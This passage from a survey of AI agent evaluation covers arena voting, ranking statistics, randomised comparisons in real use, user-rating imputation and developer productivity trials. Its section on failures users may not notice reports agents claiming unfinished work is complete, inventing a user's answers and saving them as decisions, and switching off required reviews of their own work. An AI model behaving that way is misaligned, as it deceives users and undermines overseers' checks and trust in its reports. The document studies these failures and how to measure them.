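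Some of the gaps between agents are also less certain than the researchers suggest. They report non-overlapping confidence intervals for the top two agents, which are 27 points apart and had 416 and 507 votes. In DSArena, agents with similar numbers of votes have intervals of roughly 35 to 50 points on either side, so a 27-point lead could easily be due to chance. GPT-5, in eighth place, had only 108 votes.

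Correctness was the best predictor of the vote. Agents that users marked correct more often also won more often, and when both agents were correct, users did not consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps. However, users voted and marked correctness on the same form, so a user who liked an agent's work may have been more willing to call it correct.

Users also cared about how an agent behaved during a run. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Agents that noticed and corrected their mistakes also did better, and users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request and made progress. This evidence is weaker, because Wang and colleagues measured self-correction by counting words such as "retry" and "mistake" in an agent's reasoning. Agents that used these words more were also correct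 more often, so users may simply have been rewarding better agents.

### Data analyses and websites

In DSArena, users upload their own data and ask for an analysis. They choose one model and the platform chooses the other. Both models work in the same scaffold and produce a report, usually with charts and tables. The user then picks a winner without knowing which report came from the chosen model. There are no ties. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

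Users could give reasons for their choice, and did so for 1,751 votes. They ticked "More complete" in 61% of these, "More accurate" in 48% and "Faster" in 11%. The report that took longer to produce won 69% of the time.

Three judge models then voted on 500 of the same pairs. Each agreed with the human voter 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges' votes produced different rankings from the human votes, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order.

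*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement on websites. It used 6,858 comparisons from Arena's coding site, where two agents build a website, game or other web application from the same request and the user tries both. Several of the researchers work at Arena, which has publicly released 6,390 of the comparisons.

The researchers kept only votes with a clear winner, where both websites had built successfully and their code differed by more than 5%. Users also had to spend between one and ten minutes on the websites before voting, and the median was 188 seconds. All the votes date from July 2026, and none come from the EU, the UK or several neighbouring countries.

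Given only the code, the judge model Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes. Adding a screenshot of each website raised this to 67.6%, and adding a recording of another agent clicking through each website raised it to 69.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve with recordings. A smaller model trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached about 70%.

The filters make these figures hard to compare with judges' results elsewhere. Removing ties makes prediction easier, because it leaves out the pairs that users found hardest to separate. Removing websites that failed to build makes it harder, because a judge could easily have picked the loser in those pairs. No second user voted on the same pairs, so we don't know how often users would agree. If two users would agree about as often as GDPval's experts did (71%), even a perfect judge would predict only 71% to 82% of the votes, depending on how the disagreement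 is spread over the pairs. If they would agree 90% of the time, that limit would be 90% to 95%, and the judges would be well below it.

### What voters notice

A voter can see a finished website or report but may miss what the agent did to produce it. Garcia, for example, could not have known from the chat that his departure time was wrong. DSArena users can open the code and the log of each run, but only 18% of those who gave reasons mentioned better code. Even a recording may not show every error. Wang and colleagues found that some of CoAct-1's errors happened in its code tools and never appeared on the screen that users watched.

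The case for voting is that users know what they wanted and will use the finished work. A person who plays a game for three minutes may notice that the character falls through the floor, which a judge reading the code could miss. Chi and colleagues tested this on games with features that users had complained about. Judges that could play the games recognised 71% of the broken features, compared with 63% for judges that only read the code. But this argument applies only to faults a user can find in a few minutes, so votes cannot replace an audit of the trajectory for invented figures, leaked data or actions taken without consent.

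Presentation also affects votes. Sun and colleagues estimated its influence by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(δ + η_A − η_B + αz)))

Here η is each model's strength, δ allows for a bias toward the report in position A, z is the difference in some feature, such as the number of figures, and α is the effect of that feature. The fit included nine features at once, each measured in standard deviations. A report with one standard deviation more figures had 1.68 times the odds of winning, which is a 63% chance in an otherwise even contest. Extra tables and longer running times had similar effects. Word count had no clear effect after controlling for the other features.

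Adjusting for style in this way lets an arena estimate which agent would win if both reports had the same number of figures. But figures are also part of the work. A chart can show a pattern that is hard to see in prose, and a longer run may include checks that make the answer more reliable. An adjusted ranking would remove credit for these benefits as well as for decoration.

In 37 of DSArena's comparisons, the three judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these (41%), while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. The comparison favors the judges because they had decided which report was more correct. If they were usually right, many users chose a worse analysis with better figures. People who ask an agent for statistics may not have the training to find its mistakes.

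### Close rankings and private tests

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the votes that most influence a ranking. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and fitted the ratings again. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

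The sensitivity of rankings to a few votes is less serious than it sounds. If one model leads another by 501 votes to 499, removing three of the leader's wins reverses the order, but that lead was too small to treat as real. Huang and colleagues also deliberately chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and losing a few at random would rarely matter. When Wang and colleagues altered 10% of their votes at random, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.87 with the original. An arena can deal with most of the problem by showing models with overlapping intervals as tied.

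Deliberate manipulation is harder to dismiss, because an attacker's votes would not be random. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. They also cite work showing that attackers can recognise a model from its answers even when its name is hidden. The agent arenas have only a few thousand votes each, so fewer planted votes might be enough.

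Developers can also gain an advantage within the rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons of 243 models and found that Arena let some developers test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each of 27 identical versions gets a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Counting only votes cast after release would remove this inflation, though the developer would still benefit from knowing which version voters liked best.

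Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In their experiment, adding this data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is built from the site's own prompts, so the result does not show whether the model also became better at other work.

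Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They first asked Arena about unequal treatment in November 2024. In December, Arena published a policy committing it to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that the differences continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out an unreleased model without revealing its name. They recommend that the number of versions tested be publicly limited and that every score be published permanently.

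Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks and to other companies. Constantin reports that this business reached annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026, eight months after launch. Although this doesn't show that customers get better ratings, it gives Arena a reason to keep large developers satisfied, so it is more important that outsiders can check how Arena chooses models, removes them and counts votes.

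### When one scale is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a single score and ranks them in one order, but users may not agree on that order. Suppose 60% of an arena's users write in English and prefer agent A to agent B in 70% of comparisons, while the rest write in other languages and prefer B in 70%. In the combined votes, A wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. The ranking puts A first, although 40% of users usually prefer B. If users who write in other languages became the majority, B would take the lead without either agent changing.

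Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found such disagreements in Arena's chatbot votes. They grouped the votes by prompt language and measured how often two different groups, drawn at random according to their size, would prefer opposite models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. Non-English groups, for example, tended to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall.

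Preferences can also be circular. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, B to C in 80%, and C to A in 80%. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three agents the same rating and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair, however many votes are collected.

A maximal lottery gives each agent a probability instead of a rank, chosen so that an agent drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. In the circular example, each agent gets one third. Against A, the drawn agent wins 50% of the time if it is A, 20% if it is B and 80% if it is C, which averages 50%. If one agent beats every other, it gets a probability of 1.

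This method can still neglect a minority. On Arena's data, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust version that maximizes the win rate in the worst-served group. The robust version spread the probability over four models, which helped the worst-served groups but modestly hurt the best-served ones.

For a company that has to choose one agent, a lottery is mainly a way to find a shortlist. If the company already knows its users' language or type of work, a separate ranking for that group is simpler, provided there are enough votes. Separate rankings by type of task also make sense for agents, because in Computer Agent Arena the gaps between agents were much larger for finding information than for operating menus and windows. But splitting the 2,201 votes by type of task leaves few for each pair of agents, since each pair was compared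 only 33 times on average across all tasks.

### When a run takes an hour

A chatbot can produce two answers in seconds, but agents take much longer. A comparison in Computer Agent Arena takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.24, including $0.50 for a paid voter. Wang and colleagues stopped every run at 50 steps, which may have hidden the strengths of agents that plan further ahead. DSArena's runs average 12 minutes, and some users don't wait that long. Of the unfinished runs that users stopped after the other report had arrived, 81% were stopped within ten minutes.

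If each run takes an hour, the 380 votes needed to confirm a 50-point lead would take 760 hours of agent work, and confirming a 20-point lead would take about 4,800 hours. Arenas can run agents in parallel, but each user would still have to come back an hour later and examine two large pieces of work. Users who came back might differ from those who gave up, and they might check only the parts that are easy to see. Paying experts to look more carefully would be expensive, as it is in GDPval.

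A fair comparison also needs two identical copies of the situation. An arena can copy a file or a virtual computer, but two agents cannot both change the same flight booking or email the same customer. Longer work also usually involves corrections from the user. Once the agents have done different things, they need different corrections, so the comparison depends partly on how well the user directed each one. Arena's ranking for this kind of work, Agent Arena, uses no pairwise votes.

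## Feedback and randomised comparison in real use

Agent Arena gives each user one agent instead of two. It draws on Agent Mode, a service that launched in June 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). A user asks for a website, a report or a bug fix and works with the agent until the job is done, without learning which model is behind it. Arena picks the model at random, so if sessions with one model go better than sessions with another by more than luck could explain, the model must be the cause. Nobody has to compare two large pieces of work, and the task doesn't have to be duplicated.

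### Estimating a model's effect

Arena calls its method causal tracing. After a session, a program searches the record for signals, such as whether the user approved the result. Let Y be the outcome of one session on one signal, for example 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Because chance decides which model a session gets, the sessions with model j resemble all the others on average. Their mean outcome, Ȳ_j, therefore estimates what would have happened if every session had used model j. Arena compares this with the average of all J models:

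effect of model j = Ȳ_j − (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳ_J)/J

This average counts every model equally. If Arena assigns some models more often than others, pooling all the sessions would give those models too much influence. To correct for this, each session gets a weight

w = (1/J)/p

where p is the chance of drawing the model that the session used. The baseline is then the sum of w × Y divided by the sum of w.

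Suppose there are three models and 1,000 sessions, and every user clicks to approve or disapprove.

| | Chance of assignment | Sessions | Approvals | Approval rate | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 0.67 | +10 points |
| Model B | 25% | 250 | 150 | 60% | 1.33 | 0 |
| Model C | 25% | 250 | 125 | 50% | 1.33 | −10 points |

The pooled approval rate is 62.5%, because half the sessions used the best model. The weighted baseline is 60%, so model A's effect is +10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14.

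A model's effect can change when the set of models being compared changes, even if the model itself stays the same. If a fourth model with an approval rate of 80% is added, the baseline rises to 65% and model A's effect falls to +5. The three older models stay in the same order because each one's effect falls by 5 points.

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, because the models and the users' requests change. The method could estimate the effect of other parts of an agent, such as its tools or instructions, if Arena assigned those at random too. The June leaderboard covered only the main model, the one that decides which tools to call.

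### The signals

Arena began with five signals. Most of them need something to happen in the session before there is anything to score.

| Signal | What it measures | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The user clicks |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | The user praises or complains |
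| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction | The user corrects the agent |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs before one works, with a penalty for giving up | A command fails through the agent's own mistake |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Nothing |

(Bash is a program that carries out typed commands.)

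Since 18 November, Arena (2026) has used four signals. It dropped tool hallucination and renamed confirmed success "task completion". Steerability now depends on how the user reacts to the agent's next response. The response counts as a success if the user accepts it, builds on it or redirects the agent, although a user might also redirect an agent because it misunderstood.

The bash recovery measure became bash reliability, which Arena describes both as a count of commands that fail through the agent's fault and as a count of the retries the agent needs after such a failure. These two counts can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent gets 1 command in 100 wrong and needs three retries to fix it, while another gets 20 in 100 wrong and fixes each at the first retry. The first agent is more reliable by the count of failures but less reliable by the count of retries.

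The headline score is the unweighted average of the signals, but a signal on which models differ widely still affects the ranking more than one on which they score similarly. Three of the four current signals come from the user's reactions, so an agent with a pleasant manner could score higher on all three.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows that a model can lead another by a wide margin overall but only narrowly on task completion. On 22 November, the index covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,487, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but its lead on task completion was 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat them both on that measure. If the index is a plain average of four scores on the same scale, task completion contributed one point of the 107. Fable's median task also cost $33.11 and took an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus. A programmer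 who mainly wants finished work would learn more from the task completion ranking than from the index.

### How many of the runs are long

In one week around the leaderboard's launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. About a quarter of the sessions used no tools.

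Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, so most were far shorter than the runs of hundreds of steps that are hardest to evaluate by other means. After removing sessions in which the agent was stuck in a loop, Arena counted just over 3,400 with very long chains of tool calls, about 2.7% of the week's sessions. More than half of these long sessions involved coding.

By 13 August, Arena (2026) listed 49 models. If it divided 3,400 long sessions a week equally among that many, each model would get about 70. Over several months this would add up to a useful sample, but the overall ranking combines the long sessions with far more short ones. A model that handles short requests well but goes off task after 200 steps could still rank highly.

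### Testing the causal claim

People tend to choose a stronger model for a harder job, so in most data from real use, a simple comparison of success rates can make the stronger model look worse. Agent Arena avoids this problem by assigning models at random. An outcome it records for every session therefore gives a fair comparison for the kind of people and tasks on its site.

Arena can score steerability and bash recovery only after something has gone wrong, and the model influences how often that happens. Suppose two models each work on 1,000 tasks, and both can fix half of their hard mistakes and 90% of their easy ones.

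| | Hard mistakes | Easy mistakes | Fixed after correction | Steerability | Tasks left with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Careless model | 100 | 300 | 320 | 80% | 80 |

The careless model scores 30 points higher on steerability, although it is no better at fixing mistakes and leaves more of them unfixed. Random assignment made the two full sets of 1,000 tasks similar, but not the subsets of 100 and 400 corrected tasks. Counting the tasks left with a mistake avoids this problem because it includes every task in the comparison. Tool hallucination, which Arena dropped, was the only original signal that didn't depend on an earlier event.

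Missing feedback can distort measured task completion in a similar way. Suppose two models each satisfy the user on 600 of 1,000 tasks. With the first model, 5% of users click to approve or disapprove, whether or not they are satisfied, which gives 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, or 60% approval. The second model is slow or frustrating, so more of its dissatisfied users leave without clicking. If only 2% of them click, while satisfied users still click 5% of the time, the model gets 30 approvals and 8 disapprovals, or 79%. Arena could look for this distortion by comparing how often users give feedback on each model. Very unequal rates would be a warning sign, though equal rates would not prove that the same kinds of users had clicked.

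The model can also change during a session, because Arena may switch to a different one if a response is about to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user but makes the result harder to attribute. If the result is attributed to the original model, a success may have depended on the replacement. If it is attributed to the replacement, or Arena leaves the session out, the original model's failure isn't counted. Counting each switch as a failure of the original model, or reporting how often each model needs replacing, would keep the randomised groups intact.

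### Filling in the missing ratings

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for sparse feedback by predicting the ratings users had not given. They studied more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped working, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of interactions. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars.

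Their method, PULSE, converts each session into 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages, the type of task, and whether the agent saved its code to the project at the end. A statistical model learns from the rated sessions to predict a rating from these features. The estimated average for one version of the agent is then

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

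Suppose the users who rated one version gave it 4.0 stars on average. The model predicts an average of 4.1 for those sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones, so the rated sessions probably went slightly better than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls by half the 0.2 difference, from 4.0 to 3.9. Because the formula uses the difference between two sets of predictions, a constant error, such as always predicting half a star too high, cancels out. λ is larger when the predictions follow the real ratings more closely.

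The formula's guarantee holds only if the rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues compared them on all 15 features and found one moderate difference: users who gave ratings had sent more messages. This is somewhat reassuring, but two users with the same features may still feel differently about the result, and the unhappier one may be more likely to leave without rating.

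PULSE narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 39.5%. For the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, the interval for the difference in satisfaction went from between −4% and 12% to between 2% and 8%. This is more than the accuracy of the predictions would suggest. Their correlation with real ratings was only 0.29, which was still better than three judge models managed. With many more unrated sessions than rated ones, this kind of method should shrink an interval to about

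√(1 − ρ²)

of its original width, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.29 gives a reduction of about 4%, and a reduction of 40% needs a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model predicted some ratings it had already seen in training, which would make its predictions look more accurate and the intervals too narrow. Until someone resolves this, the wider intervals from the ratings alone are the safer ones to use.

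Chen and colleagues used PULSE to run randomised comparisons of two versions of the agent at a time. User satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% higher than with GPT-5. Changes to the scaffold had smaller effects. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%, and summarising old parts of the conversation sooner saved money without noticeably lowering satisfaction.

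GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The largest disagreement was on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 35 ratings, so the individual figures are rough. The overall preference for Claude is better supported, but it applies to only one scaffold, and GPT-5 might have done better in another.

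Sessions with GPT-5 also contained 32% fewer user messages, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up. Fewer messages could instead mean that the agent needed less help, but the low ratings make that less likely here. Either way, the choice of model can change how much people interact with it. Since people who send more messages are more likely to leave a rating, the model may affect who gives feedback as well as what they say.

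### Failures that users may not notice

Arena found that when agents fell short of a request with several parts, they usually left one part incomplete. Less often, the agent presented the unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls bluffing. A user may click "approve" if they believe the agent.

In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for failures of this kind. Arena defines three:

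- Unauthorised action: the agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions.
- False attribution: the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- Deceptive completion: the agent claims to have finished a task when it has not.

Unauthorised actions became more serious later that month, when users could start connecting their email, calendars and online storage to the agent. It could then make mistakes that can't be undone, such as sending an email, whereas mistakes in a temporary workspace are easy to discard.

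Evidence of these failures has to come from the trajectory. As with outcome checks, the ranking can be wrong if the detection method misses one model's failures more often than another's.

Researchers measured similar behaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from their own work. They looked for overselling, where the agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work even though the agent had the information to be accurate. Writing "all tests pass" without having run the tests is overselling, but misreading a confusing result is only a mistake.

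The judge model, Claude Opus 5, compared each claim about the work with the commands and results in the record. It marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into a live product. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe finding and decided whether to uphold it. The researchers read disputed cases and revised the judge's instructions.

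Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. In one, an agent had to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen questions went unanswered. The agent made up the answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked. Severe cases of agents weakening a check on their own work, for example by switching off a required review, occurred in 1.9% of sessions, and some sessions may have contained both problems.

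These rates are probably too low, because the judge needed strong evidence in the record to call a case severe, and an agent's omissions are harder to detect than its false statements. The rate for weakened checks depends heavily on who was in the sample, since almost half of the severe cases came from one user whose projects had unusually detailed review rules. If its work resembled the sample, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a week would see about 18 severe cases of overselling, based on the 1.8% rate.

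The study can't show which models oversell most, because different people used different models for different work. Arena assigns models at random, so if it applied the same judge to all its sessions, the models would have faced similar users and tasks, and differences between their rates of overselling would be much easier to interpret.

### Whether the agent saves time

Agent Arena compares models with one another, so even the best effect on its leaderboard does not show that users are better off with an agent than without one. METR tested this with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), though the developers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley,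 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on users' impressions. A developer who feels faster may approve of the agent and praise it, and Arena would record a success. Work with an agent might feel quicker because it takes less effort, even when it takes longer. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so the result is now out of date.

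METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but METR believes AI probably saved developers more time than these estimates indicate.

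METR's main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because METR might have told them to do the work without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less incentive to accept the restriction.

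Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on the tasks developers submit and by 50% on the tasks they hold back, and the held-back tasks would take up a fifth of their working time without AI. The trial would measure a saving of 5%, but the saving over all their work would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%.

Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took, because they did other work while waiting. METR considers these problems less severe than the missing tasks, but they will grow as people hand over longer jobs. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and a return to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit,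 but would also make the work less like their own.

Surveying people is much easier than running a randomised trial. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI tools had made people three times as fast. That would mean 67% less time on a task, a far larger reduction than even the favourable end of the trial's intervals. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so both results could be right. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speedup.

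### OpenAI's record of its own agents

AI companies can also track how agents perform on work delegated by their own staff. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed its staff's research tasks without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

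Real tasks have no answer key, so a person or a system has to judge whether the agent succeeded. For an earlier set of figures, covering January to July, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "agentic classifier", an AI system that looked for evidence of how each task had ended. The human time for each task was also an estimate. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

If the November figures come from the same method, omitting the uncertain outcomes could matter a great deal. Suppose the classifier labels 100 tasks as 35 successes, 35 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate is 50% because it covers only the 70 tasks with a clear outcome, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Uncertain outcomes may be especially common in research, where a flawed experiment can look fine for weeks.

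Requiring that nobody intervened makes the measure stricter. In the earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents might have succeeded without help, because a researcher watching an agent may correct it before it can notice its own mistake.

The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so the rise could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better agents. Suppose staff delegated only the two kinds of task with the highest and lowest success rates. If 10% were checks on training runs and 90% were inference coding, agents would complete about 30% of them. If the shares shifted to 40% and 60%, the rate would rise to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's real mix has many more kinds of work, and its models did improve over those months. OpenAI could separate the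 two explanations by giving a random sample of its October tasks to the model it was using in March.
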